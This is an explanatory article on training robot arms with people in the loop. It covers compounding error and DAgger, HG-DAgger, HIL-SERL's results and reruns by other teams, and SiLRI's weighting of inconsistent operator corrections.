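# Training robots with people in the loop, and who supervises them

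## How robots learn from people, and what it means to be in the loop

Human-in-the-loop robot learning is a family of methods for training robots while people operate, correct or grade them. Most of the work concerns manipulation, in which a robot grasps, moves or uses objects. From the late twentieth century into the 2010s, engineers mostly wrote explicit rules for such movements. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, a survey by Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes how learning by imitation and learning by trial and error then spread, and how researchers have recently combined both with large models of images and language.

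Robots that learn from people need someone to show them the task, judge whether an attempt worked, or take the controls before something breaks. Stopping an ordinary industrial machine doesn't change how it runs the next day, but stopping one of these robots may add to its training data, in which case the person supervising the robot is also teaching it.

### A robot arm that plugs in a cable

A robot arm on a workbench has to pick up a plug and push it into a socket. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) gives two reasons why this is hard. An alignment error of one millimetre can make every attempt fail, and once the plug touches the socket, the arm has to push hard enough to overcome a lot of friction.

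Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, trained an arm on this task among others. Two cameras sit on its wrist and a third overlooks the scene. A program called the policy takes in the images, the arm's speed, the forces on it and the opening of the gripper, and outputs the next small movement ten times a second. The policy is produced by training rather than written by hand.

A person can also control the arm directly, which is called teleoperation. Luo and colleagues use a SpaceMouse, a knob on the desk that the operator pushes and twists to move the gripper. A recording of the operator doing the whole task this way is called a demonstration. Each of their tasks starts with 20 successful demonstrations.

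Imitation learning turns demonstrations into a policy. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the computer adjusts the policy to make the person's actions as probable as possible, given what the sensors showed at the time (*Physical AI*, 2026). Demonstrations are useful because they capture things that are hard to put into words or code. The same survey gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

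Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no recording of the right movement. The designers define a numerical reward, in Luo and colleagues' case a positive number when the plug goes in and a small penalty for every step before that. The arm tries different movements, and training shifts the policy towards those that collected more reward. The computer usually also fits a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation, so that it can credit a good approach before the plug has gone in. This is difficult on a physical arm because attempts take time, the arm gets stuck, and somebody has to put the plug back on the table.

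Researchers therefore combine learning from people with reinforcement learning (RL). *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, a method that adds demonstrations and live corrections to RL. Luo and colleagues build on the same idea. In their own tests on five tasks, their robot arm reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training.

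### Why copying fails

If the operator can demonstrate the task perfectly, why not just record more demonstrations and skip the corrections?

Suppose all 20 recordings show the plug coming down straight over the socket. The policy copies them well, but in one attempt it drifts two millimetres to the left. No recording shows what to do from there, so the next movement is closer to a guess and may well push the plug further off. Now the plug is scraping along the housing, the forces on the gripper appear in no recording, and the guesses get worse. Researchers call this compounding error and have known about it for as long as they have trained machines by imitation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it to Pomerleau's work of 1988.

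A policy can match the recordings almost perfectly and still fail this way, because the recordings cover only situations the operator reached. More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had a person demonstrate steering in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. The copied policy didn't improve with more laps. The laps were much alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. In a second test, on a version of Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. The copied policy often left Mario stuck up against one, a position the planner had never been in.

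Ross and colleagues also state how bad this can get. Let the task last T steps, and let each step cost something between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert visited. Then the total cost of running the copied policy satisfies

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²e

If a robot has a probability e of making its first mistake at any given step, the chance that it makes one within T steps is at most about Te. That mistake can ruin every step after it, up to T steps, so the expected number of ruined steps is at most about T²e.

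With e = 0.001 and T = 500 steps, or 50 seconds for an arm that moves ten times a second, the bound is 0.001 × 250,000 = 250. A policy that disagrees with the expert once in a thousand steps could therefore lose the equivalent of half the task. Doubling the task's length quadruples the bound to 1,000, the equivalent of the entire longer task.

That is an upper bound, and real tasks may fall far below it, but errors do grow quadratically in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous answer. With the same two numbers, his formula gives about 92 expected mistakes in 500 predictions, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of predictions gives only half a mistake.

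### DAgger: labels for the situations the robot reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts with a policy trained to copy an expert's demonstrations. That policy then runs, mistakes included, and the expert reviews the situations it got into and gives the action they would have taken in each. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as asking whether they agree with an action and, if not, what should have happened instead. The computer adds the new answers to the old data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. At the end, researchers keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

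In the kart game, a policy that DAgger had trained for 15 rounds, at one lap per round, never fell off the track.

The guarantee changes as well. For DAgger the bound becomes

cost of the learned policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTe + a constant

Here u is the most extra cost that one wrong move by the policy can cause by the end of the task if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and doesn't grow with the length of the task. The whole improvement depends on this recoverability condition. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, against 250 for pure copying (leaving the constant aside).

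If the cable arm places a plug two millimetres off, it can lift the plug, shift it and try again, but it can't recover from bending a contact pin. If one wrong move can bend the pin and spoil the remaining 500 steps, u is 500 and the bound is back at 250. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the condition similarly, as the most that any single departure from the expert can worsen the outcome in any situation, assuming the expert acts from then on.

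The comparison of 250 with 0.5 makes DAgger look a little better than it is. The e in the second bound is measured on the situations the learned policy gets into, which are often messier than the expert's, so keeping it to one in a thousand may be harder. The theory also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and every round takes the expert's time.

Researchers dispute whether copying is as weak as the quadratic bound suggests. Foster and colleagues show that when a robot copies a deterministic expert, its shortfall relative to the expert grows at most linearly with the length of the task, provided that training uses logarithmic loss as its measure of error and one policy serves for all time steps. Under those conditions, asking the expert interactively can't improve on this guarantee without further assumptions. The result also assumes that the policy could in principle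 represent the expert's behaviour. Foster and colleagues grant that interactive learning probably helps in practice, for reasons the current theory is too coarse to capture.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, answer that results of this kind suit discrete choices, such as the next word or chess move, where a copy can be exactly right, but a robot's movements are continuous, so a copy is always slightly off. They construct problems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable, yet the error of any equally simple copy grows exponentially with the length of the task. In those problems, this growth can be avoided without asking the expert again if the policy commits to several movements at a time, or if it is a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing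 noise. Widely spread demonstrations also help. But if the system is unstable, they prove that no method of learning from recordings alone is safe from exponential growth in error.

Data from a simulated task suggest a less dramatic effect than either bound does. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies to screw a leg onto a table top. Compounding error clearly affected the policies' performance with 100 demonstrations, but it was a minor factor with 200 or more.

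So I would not take 250 against 0.5 as a forecast of what corrections will do for any particular arm. There is still a narrower case for corrections, because a fixed set of recordings holds no information about places the operator never went, and a robot trained on few recordings of a precise task can easily end up in those places.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward for human experts because they don't fully control the robot. In its simplest form, the policy drives while the expert supplies actions that the robot never carries out. In the general form, a weighted random choice at each step determines whether the robot carries out the expert's action or the policy's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feeling the effect of what they do. When that feedback is missing, or switches on and off several times a second,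 the controls seem to lag, the person overcorrects, and the labels get worse. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) also criticizes constant switching, which can make the system oscillate.

In Kelly and colleagues' alternative, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the policy runs until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes control, returns the robot to safety without interference, and hands control back. Only the person's actions during that recovery go into the training data.

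Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked vehicles on a two-lane road. Every method started with a policy copied from 10,000 recorded actions, then went through five more rounds of training, each adding up to 2,000 new actions. On the real test car, over the first 5,000 samples of driving, the copied policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy had one of each, and HG-DAgger's had neither. These counts are small, and Kelly and colleagues say the on-car results carry limited statistical weight. Their simulations give firmer support. HG-DAgger learned faster, while DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. They suspect that the apparent lag spoiled the human labels, but they did not test that separately.

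The driver took over only to avoid a crash, but the timing of these interventions also helped the researchers identify where the policy was weak. The policy in these tests was a group of neural networks, and the spread of their outputs measured its uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues logged the uncertainty each time the driver took over and averaged the last quarter of the log to get a threshold. When they started the simulated car in situations above the threshold, it collided about 12 times as often per metre as when it started below, and left the road about 20 times as often.

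Kelly and colleagues note in a footnote that HG-DAgger does not suit settings where the person cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it. Safety during training depends entirely on the person's ability to do so. Corrections are also limited in what they can teach. Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of a semi-automated HG-DAgger on the table-leg task, adding 40 corrections per round and using recordings of failures to choose afterwards when to intervene. The corrections mostly fixed plain errors such as missed insertions, but the policy still hovered over the hole and lined up again and again. It had learned from demonstrations with human-like pauses and repeated alignments, and it used only the last two camera frames, too few to tell how long a pause had lasted. The corrections contained the same pauses.

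The method is still in use. *DeMaVLA* (2026) applies human-in-the-loop DAgger to train a vision-language-action model (VLA) to handle cloth and other soft objects. A VLA is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

### The jobs a person can have

"In the loop" covers several different jobs. For the cable arm they look like this:

| Job | What the person does | What the robot learns from it |
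|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Plugs in the cable from start to finish by teleoperation | A full sequence of movements to copy |
| Corrector | Watches the policy run, takes control when it goes wrong, hands control back | The correction, and in some methods that the movements just before it were poor |
| Grader of success | Looks at the socket and labels the attempt a success or a failure | Which attempts to repeat, but no movements |
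| Remote helper | Frees a stuck arm from another room or another country | As much as a corrector teaches, or nothing, depending on whether anyone trains on the recording |
| Final check | Approves, rejects or stops the finished system | Nothing |

One person often holds several of these jobs in the same hour. For oversight, the most important distinction is between the last row and the rest. A person is in the training loop if their actions change the policy the robot runs later, whether or not they touch the controls. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes a tradition called shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control the same movement, but the robot's part usually comes from a ready-made controller that learns nothing from the person. By contrast, someone who only clicks "failed" after each attempt is in the training loop if the clicks serve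 as rewards.

A single intervention can both prevent damage and provide training data. Suppose the arm is about to press a tilted plug down on the contacts, and the operator uses the SpaceMouse to lift it clear. The safety action has worked as soon as the plug comes up. Luo and colleagues' system also adds the operator's movements to its store of human actions for training. It gives up to ten of the policy's own movements just before the push, a second's worth, a lower value than the movement a reference policy would have made. If the operator keeps control until the plug is in, that last stretch also counts as a successful example, but a brief nudge does not. If the pin is already bent, the operator can mark the situation as unrecoverable, which teaches the value function to expect no reward from there.

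Protecting the equipment and teaching the robot can require different timing. To protect the plug, the operator should step in at the first wobble. But HG-DAgger learns only from recoveries, so an operator who always steps in early never records how to recover from more serious trouble. Waiting for a more useful recovery risks damaging the hardware. The operator also has fewer recoveries to record as the robot improves. In Kelly and colleagues' last round, the policy needed so little help that they collected fewer labels than planned. In other designs, software rather than the operator decides when the operator should step in.

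Arrangements that put a person in the loop, from a laboratory bench to a robotaxi, differ in who the person is, what that person can see and stop, and what the system learns from what they do.

A person and a policy may have different views of the same task, which complicates what it means to be in the loop. In *Res-HIL* (2026), an arm routes a cable around an obstacle before inserting the end. The two gripper cameras do not show the obstacle during the routing, so an operator standing at the bench can correct for something missing from the policy's input. Only a third camera, off to the side, shows the obstacle.

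In Kelly and colleagues' test car experiment, two people were in the loop in different ways. One driver had an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals and could see the simulated road and simulated parked cars. This driver took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button, and the system learned from every recovery and from the timing of every intervention. A separate safety driver monitored the vehicle the whole time, on a real test area where testing had to halt when pedestrians or other vehicles sometimes wandered in. The safety driver was about as close as the experiment came to a final check, but the training procedure did not use anything this driver did.

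## HIL-SERL: one operator corrects one robot for an hour or two

Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu, Jeffrey Wu and Sergey Levine built HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) at the University of California, Berkeley. They described it in a 2024 preprint, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, which *Science Robotics* published in 2025. (The Luo of *ReF-HIL*, at Tsinghua University, is a different researcher.) One operator watches one robot practise one task, usually for one to two and a half hours, and takes over when the robot goes wrong. In the Berkeley tests, the finished policies succeeded in 100 trials out of 100.

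HIL-SERL developed from a system that used no human corrections. In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave a robot arm 20 demonstrations of each task and then let it practise by reinforcement learning. After 20 minutes it could insert a component into a circuit board, and after 31 minutes it could press a cable into a clip. It succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Researchers at the University of Washington installed the same software on their own arm, which learned in 19 minutes to insert a peg and also succeeded in all 100 trials. So some precise tasks don't need human corrections. The Berkeley team added corrections to train robots on longer tasks, two-arm tasks and tasks with flexible parts.

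### The training loop

To define success, the operator first drives the robot through the task with the SpaceMouse and clicks a button on the mouse whenever the robot has finished. About 200 recorded moments of success and 1,000 of anything else are enough to train a classifier, a small neural network that detects from the camera images whether the task is complete. Collecting these examples takes about five minutes. The classifiers for the different tasks were right on 95 to 99% of their test images.

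The classifier then supplies the reward, which is positive when it detects a success and zero otherwise. In tasks that involve grasping, a small penalty discourages the policy from opening and closing the gripper unnecessarily.

With a learned reward, a policy that searches for high reward may find situations that fool the classifier, a risk *SERL* had already described. To counter this, SERL's software can give the classifier every situation the policy visits as a new example of failure. For some tasks, the HIL-SERL team collected extra examples of the classifier's mistakes and trained it on them.

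Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a data store called the demo buffer. The policy then starts controlling the real robot, choosing an action ten times a second. A separate program, the learner, trains a newer version of the policy in the background and periodically sends it to the robot.

The operator watches and can take control at any step. While they push the SpaceMouse, their movements replace the policy's. Everything the policy does by itself goes into a second store, the RL buffer. The operator's corrections go into both stores.

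The learner draws half of every training batch from each buffer, however full they are. One of the tasks is to insert a memory card into a computer motherboard. If each of its 20 demonstrations lasts ten seconds, the demo buffer starts with 2,000 steps, while the whole training run produced 32,000. By the end, leaving corrections aside, the learner would sample a demonstrated step about 16 times as often as one of the policy's own. Corrections also go into the small demo buffer, so a few seconds of the operator's work can have a large influence.

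### What the learner does with the data

The learning algorithm is RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), from Ball, Smith and colleagues' *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023). It is off-policy, so it can learn from movements the current policy didn't choose, such as those of a person or an older version of the policy.

RLPD trains two networks together. One is the critic, a value function that rates a movement in a given situation, assuming the robot then follows its current policy.

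For each recorded step, the learner adds the reward received to a slightly reduced estimate of future reward. The critic's loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the squared difference between this sum and the critic's own estimate for the step. At first, only the moment of success provides reliable information. Over many updates, its value spreads back one movement at a time, until the critic can rate an approach several seconds before the card reaches the slot.

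The other network, the policy, is trained to choose movements that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for varied choices so that it keeps exploring. Neither network's loss includes a term for imitating the operator. DAgger trains a policy to copy the operator's corrections, but HIL-SERL uses them as evidence about what leads to reward, so the policy can find something better.

The learner can also find a faster way to do the task. In the memory-card task, it discounts future reward by 3% per step. With a reward of 1 for success, finishing in 4.8 seconds, HIL-SERL's average time, has a value of about 0.23 at the start. Finishing in 8.3 seconds, the average for the imitation policy that the team compared it with, has a value of about 0.08.

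Learning this way can go badly wrong when the critic has to rate movements that don't appear in the data, because it may greatly overestimate their value. The policy then shifts towards those movements, and the next round of estimates builds on the error. Ball and colleagues saw estimates grow out of control this way in simulated tasks. They stopped it with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic and so caps its estimates. They also made many updates per recorded step to learn more from scarce data.

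The operator can cause overestimation as well. The Berkeley team warns against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, especially early in training. Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua explain how this can mislead a critic. When a person rescues an attempt and completes it, some of the credit goes to the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. In the Berkeley team's experience, specific corrections with free exploration in between worked better. But they also report that their own interventions were long and sparse while the policy was immature, so operators seem to learn through practice how much help is too much.

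### Results at Berkeley

The tasks included assembling parts of a computer motherboard, an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, threading a timing belt over pulleys, and using a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each task below.

| Task | Training time (hours) | Success of the imitation policy | Average time per task, imitation / HIL-SERL (seconds) |
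|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 / 3.3 |
| USB plug, grasp and insert | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 / 6.7 |
| USB cable into clip | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 / 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 / 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 / 2.4 |
| Car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Handover between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 / 13.6 |
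| Timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 / 7.2 |
| Jenga whipping | 1.25 | 8% | not given |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Average | | 49.7% | 9.6 / 5.4 |

HIL-SERL roughly doubled the average success rate, from 49.7% to 100%, which the paper reports as a 101% improvement. The robot also finished 1.8 times as fast on average. The gains varied a lot by task. Imitation already succeeded at the cable clip task 95% of the time, and HIL-SERL was barely faster at flipping. Training on the timing belt task took six hours, well over the one to two and a half hours given in the paper's summary.

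On ten of the twelve tasks, the paper compares HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over and the policy copies the recovery. Both methods had the same number of demonstrations and episodes and a similar amount of intervention, so the comparison is a reasonable test of what reinforcement learning adds to the same human effort. In the whipping and flipping tasks, where taking over mid-movement is difficult, the imitation policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations instead.

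Reinforcement learning got much more out of the corrections because the HIL-SERL policy practised its own recoveries as well as learning from a person's. An HG-DAgger policy can only copy recoveries that a person has shown it. In the dashboard task, the HIL-SERL policy learned to lift both arms off a jammed part and approach again. The team also mapped where the gripper went while learning to insert the memory card. Under HIL-SERL, its paths gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, and the critic's ratings inside the funnel became more sensitive to small changes in movement. Under HG-DAgger, the paths stayed more spread out.

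A hundred successes in a row is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that a policy never fails. A policy that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 100 trials. The evidence for the full shelf is weaker, with ten successes in ten assemblies. Scripted movements linked its three policies, and each policy had up to two attempts.

### How much came from the corrections

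On three tasks, the team also tested the system with parts removed. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of trials on the memory card task, 0% on the dashboard task and 100% on the flipping task. The full system, with a tenth as many demonstrations plus corrections, reached 100% on all three.

So corrections were decisive for the dashboard, very useful for the memory card and unnecessary for flipping. Jenga whipping didn't use them either. The robot started from 30 demonstrations, and a person graded each attempt after it ended. The experiment didn't test corrections without demonstrations, so it can't show whether demonstrations are needed when an operator can correct the robot.

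*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes three situations in which a person has to step in during HIL-SERL training. Sometimes the arm settles into tiny back-and-forth movements around one spot. Sometimes the critic's estimates are wrong and the policy keeps steering away from the target. At other times, the policy is exploring normally and is about to hit something. In the first two cases, the robot might eventually recover without help, but it could waste much of the session first.

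Liu and colleagues also ran SERL, which learns without corrections, on tasks such as inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon. It failed all 50 test trials with the plug after 8 minutes of training and all 50 with the spoon after 35 minutes. It may have improved with more time, so these results mainly show that learning these tasks without corrections is slow.

The Berkeley policies needed less help as they improved. The team measured the intervention rate as the share of time steps in an attempt when the operator had control, averaged over the latest 20 attempts. The rate started high and eventually reached zero in training. With HG-DAgger, it did not fall consistently. Jianlan Luo told Tech Briefs in 2025 that he had to "babysit" the robot for perhaps the first 30% and could then gradually pay less attention.

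An operator can lower the intervention rate just by waiting longer to step in, so a falling rate alone doesn't prove that the robot is learning. The success curves during training can also be misleading. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), which studies poor operator corrections, points out that earlier work counted attempts as successes even when a person had helped. The final 100-trial evaluations are therefore better evidence for HIL-SERL.

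### One task in one prepared workspace

Each of these policies does one job. A robot that has learned to insert the memory card has to start from scratch to learn to insert the solid-state drive, with a new classifier, new demonstrations and another session with the operator.

The starting positions varied little. For the memory card, the team varied the gripper's position within 4 centimetres in each horizontal direction and its rotation within 6 degrees. For the drive, the limits were 2 centimetres and 1 degree. The team did not vary either for handover, whipping or flipping. The robot usually began with the card in its gripper.

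The policies coped with some surprises inside this workspace. When somebody forced the gripper open, the robot picked the object up again, and it could insert a memory card while the motherboard was moving. These were individual demonstrations, without measured success rates. The team says it didn't test the method in unstructured environments, and that much longer tasks may need too much practice.

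The training times also include time when the robot wasn't practicing. The memory-card run took an hour and a half, but its 32,000 steps, at ten a second, account for only about 53 minutes. The rest went to scripted movements, deliberate stops and computation. In the dashboard, handover, timing-belt and some other tasks, a person had to put the parts back after every attempt, so someone was still needed even when the intervention rate was zero.

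### When other teams run it

Several teams have since run HIL-SERL as a baseline for their own methods. Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua found that it almost completely failed in their tests. They adapted the public code to a different arm, gave every method the same demonstrations, and tested the final policies in 60 trials per task.

| Task in the Tsinghua tests | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | ReF-HIL |
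|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 16.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a bottle cap | 1.7% | 76.7% | 100% |
| Gear assembly | 6.7% | 38.3% | 95.0% |
| Plug insertion | 0% | 5.0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cable branches | 0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

At Berkeley, HIL-SERL beat HG-DAgger on every task where the two competed. Here HG-DAgger won all five.

Training time may explain part of this. ReF-HIL learned each task within about an hour. If HIL-SERL trained for about as long in that comparison, it had less time than most of the Berkeley policies. But time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), HIL-SERL reached 10% on an assembly task after 140 minutes of training. Across five tasks, it averaged 58% after a mean training time of 80.7 minutes.

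Other reruns went much better. *UniIntervene* (2026), which presents a system where a model takes over most of the corrections, reports that HIL-SERL averaged 81% success on five tasks. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), reports 83.67% on five tasks. HIL-SERL reached 100% on six tasks in a comparison by Liu and colleagues, who used the time it took as the reference for their own method but didn't vary the starting positions.

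All of these teams were presenting a competing method or an extension, so they had more reason to tune their own system than the baseline. The same was true of the Berkeley team when it ran HG-DAgger. The Tsinghua figures also come from repeated tests of the final policies, not repeated training runs, so one unlucky training run could have affected them heavily. *SERL* had also argued that an algorithm's implementation can affect performance as much as the choice of algorithm.

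The operator may be one of those details. HIL-SERL is sensitive to how a person intervenes, because long rescues can inflate the critic's estimates. HG-DAgger has no critic, so it doesn't have this problem. HIL-SERL could therefore do worse than HG-DAgger when a team has less practice correcting the way HIL-SERL needs. None of these comparisons tested this explanation, but it would fit the Tsinghua results.

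The reruns also suggest that the operator can spend roughly a third to a half of a session controlling the robot. In *UniIntervene*, a person controlled the robot for 34.3% of all steps during HIL-SERL training. The share was 47.1% in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, and *UniIntervene++* reports a human intervention rate of 54.03%. These figures are averages over all of training, so they don't contradict a rate that ends at zero.

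The Berkeley results are a good reason to spend an afternoon correcting a robot on a single valuable task in a fixed workspace. But results in the reruns ranged from near zero to 100%, so another laboratory can't count on getting the same result.

### What the operator can see, stop and teach

The operator at Berkeley was an expert, and at least some of the time it was Jianlan Luo himself. An operator standing near the robot can see the whole workspace, while the policy receives small cropped camera images and readings of the arm's position, speed and forces. The same person demonstrates the task, defines success, corrects the policy and decides when to stop it.

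However, the input device limits how well the operator can control the robot. A SpaceMouse works well for guiding a gripper, but a hand with many fingers is harder to control. *HiFun* (2026), which trains such hands to use tools, leaves some HIL-SERL results blank because operators couldn't reliably make corrections by directly controlling the arm and hand when contact mattered.

A second protection doesn't depend on the operator's attention. In tasks that involve pressing parts together, the policy only chooses a target position. A low-level controller moves the arm towards it, updating 1,000 times a second and acting like a damped spring between the arm and the target. An ordinary spring pulls harder the further it is stretched, so a target three centimetres below a tabletop would make the arm push hard against the table. The controller therefore limits how far the target can be from the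 arm, which also limits the force.

Restricting the policy to small movements could make the arm take far too long to reach the part it is working on. Luo and colleagues explain in *SERL* that a delicate circuit board might allow only a few micrometres per movement, and the policy makes only ten movements a second. The fast controller can instead let the target advance in tiny increments while the arm moves freely, and hold the target back as soon as the arm meets resistance.

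The operator's commands replace the policy's before they reach this controller, so the same limit applies to a clumsy push on the SpaceMouse. The exceptions are the whipping and flipping tasks, where the policy commands forces directly and the Berkeley team describes no comparable limit.

The force limit protects the parts and the arm from hard contact, but the operator still has to judge whether the robot is doing the right thing. According to Luo, the operator can watch less closely as training goes on.

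The system learns from the operator's demonstrations, success labels and corrections, but not directly from the decision to intervene. When the operator lifts a tilted card away from its slot, the lifting movement goes into both buffers. The policy's last movement before the takeover goes into the RL buffer with the same zero reward as any other unfinished step, and nothing in the data marks it as a movement the operator chose to stop.

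## SiLRI and ROVE: when the operator's corrections are poor

HIL-SERL gives a lot of weight to the operator's corrections, which helps only if the corrections are good. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The researchers rated about 40,000 steps of the corrections with a value function trained separately for each task. The corrections scored worse than human demonstrations of the same tasks and didn't consistently bring the task closer to completion.

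Some of the apparent mistakes may have been different ways of doing the job. By the end of training, the robot preferred different movements from those the participants had made in the same situations, although both succeeded about 70 to 80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that a person might grasp an object from the left while the policy has learned to grasp it from the right.

### SiLRI: copying the operator where the operator is consistent

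*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (December 2025) presents SiLRI, a method that decides in each situation how closely to copy the operator. One task is to hang a Chinese knot, a decorative knotted cord, on a small hook. Across 20 demonstrations, people picked up the knot in much the same way, but their movements varied a lot when the task needed precision.

The researchers measure this variation as entropy. They fit a normal distribution with spread σ to the human movements in each situation. For one direction of movement, the entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²), so it rises and falls with σ. During training, a neural network estimates the average and σ from the demonstrations and corrections, and SiLRI uses σ directly.

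SiLRI then sets a limit on how far the policy may depart from the average human movement:

D ≤ 6σ + 0.1

D is the squared distance between the two movements. To enforce the limit, SiLRI uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works like a price for breaking a rule. It is "state-wise" because a network outputs a separate λ for each situation. The policy is trained to minimise

(−Q + λD) / (λ + 1)

where Q is the critic's rating of the movement. While D is over the limit, λ rises and training puts more weight on copying the person. Once D is under the limit, λ falls and the critic's rating counts for more.

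Suppose movements range from −1 to 1, the average human movement is 0, and the critic rates 0.8 highest, with ratings falling as the square of the distance from 0.8. The policy differs from the person in only one direction. The spreads below are invented, but the limit comes from SiLRI.

| | Picking up the knot | Hanging it on the hook |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of human movements, σ | 0.01 | 0.10 |
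| Limit on D | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| D for the critic's favourite movement | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| λ settles at about | 1 | 0 |
| Movement the policy learns | 0.4 | 0.8 |

At the pick-up, 0.64 is far over the limit, so λ rises until the policy has moved back to 0.4, where D equals the limit of 0.16. At the hook, the action the critic rates highest is within the limit, so the policy can take it. Even if the operator were perfectly consistent, the added 0.1 would let the policy move about 0.32 away.

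But an operator can be consistent without being skilled. If an operator has a bad habit, σ is small and SiLRI holds the policy to that habit, while an operator who alternates between two good grasps has a large σ. In these experiments, one operator handled all the online training on a given task, so σ mostly measured that person's own consistency.

### What SiLRI achieved

The researchers tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two types of robot arm. Besides the knot, these included inserting a USB plug, folding a rag, opening a cabinet and picking a spoon out of a bowl. Training took 40 to 65 minutes per task. They compared SiLRI with HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger and ConRFT, which fine-tunes a pretrained VLA on recordings and then continues with live human interventions.

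The researchers tested each method on four tasks, running 15 undisturbed trials and 15 in which someone moved the object during the attempt. The table gives both success rates, undisturbed first.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% / 7% | 93% / 33% | 100% / 47% | 100% / 93% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53% / 27% | 27% / 20% | 47% / 27% | 67% / 47% |
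| Hanging the knot | 53% / 27% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 53% |
| Picking up the spoon | 87% / 27% | 47% / 27% | 87% / 60% | 87% / 80% |

The paper reports that SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, saving 18 minutes. That can't hold for every task, since SiLRI reached only 67% with the T-shaped block. HIL-SERL also faced harder conditions than it had at Berkeley. Objects could move up to 30 centimetres along each axis, and the robot could rotate its gripper freely, so it had many more possibilities to search by trial and error.

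HG-DAgger did better than the reinforcement learning methods for the first ten minutes. On the knot task, it later fell to 40% success as more poor corrections came in, while SiLRI rose to 100% after an hour. On the bin-closing task, a version of SiLRI with λ fixed at 0.5 also started quickly and then got worse as poor corrections accumulated, which is good evidence that the changing λ matters.

The researchers also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on the T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per successful attempt and the unskilled one 125. Averaged over the two operators, SiLRI reached about 74% success and HG-DAgger 63%, and HG-DAgger's results varied much more. But each method was trained only once with each operator, so this is weak evidence that SiLRI protects a robot from an unskilled operator.

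The operators followed written rules on when to step in. The operator completes the first three to five attempts for the robot. After that, oddly for a supervisor, the operator is supposed to leave the robot alone when it goes badly wrong, until the attempt times out. The operator steps in early only on the attempt after the same serious deviation has happened twice in the same place. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

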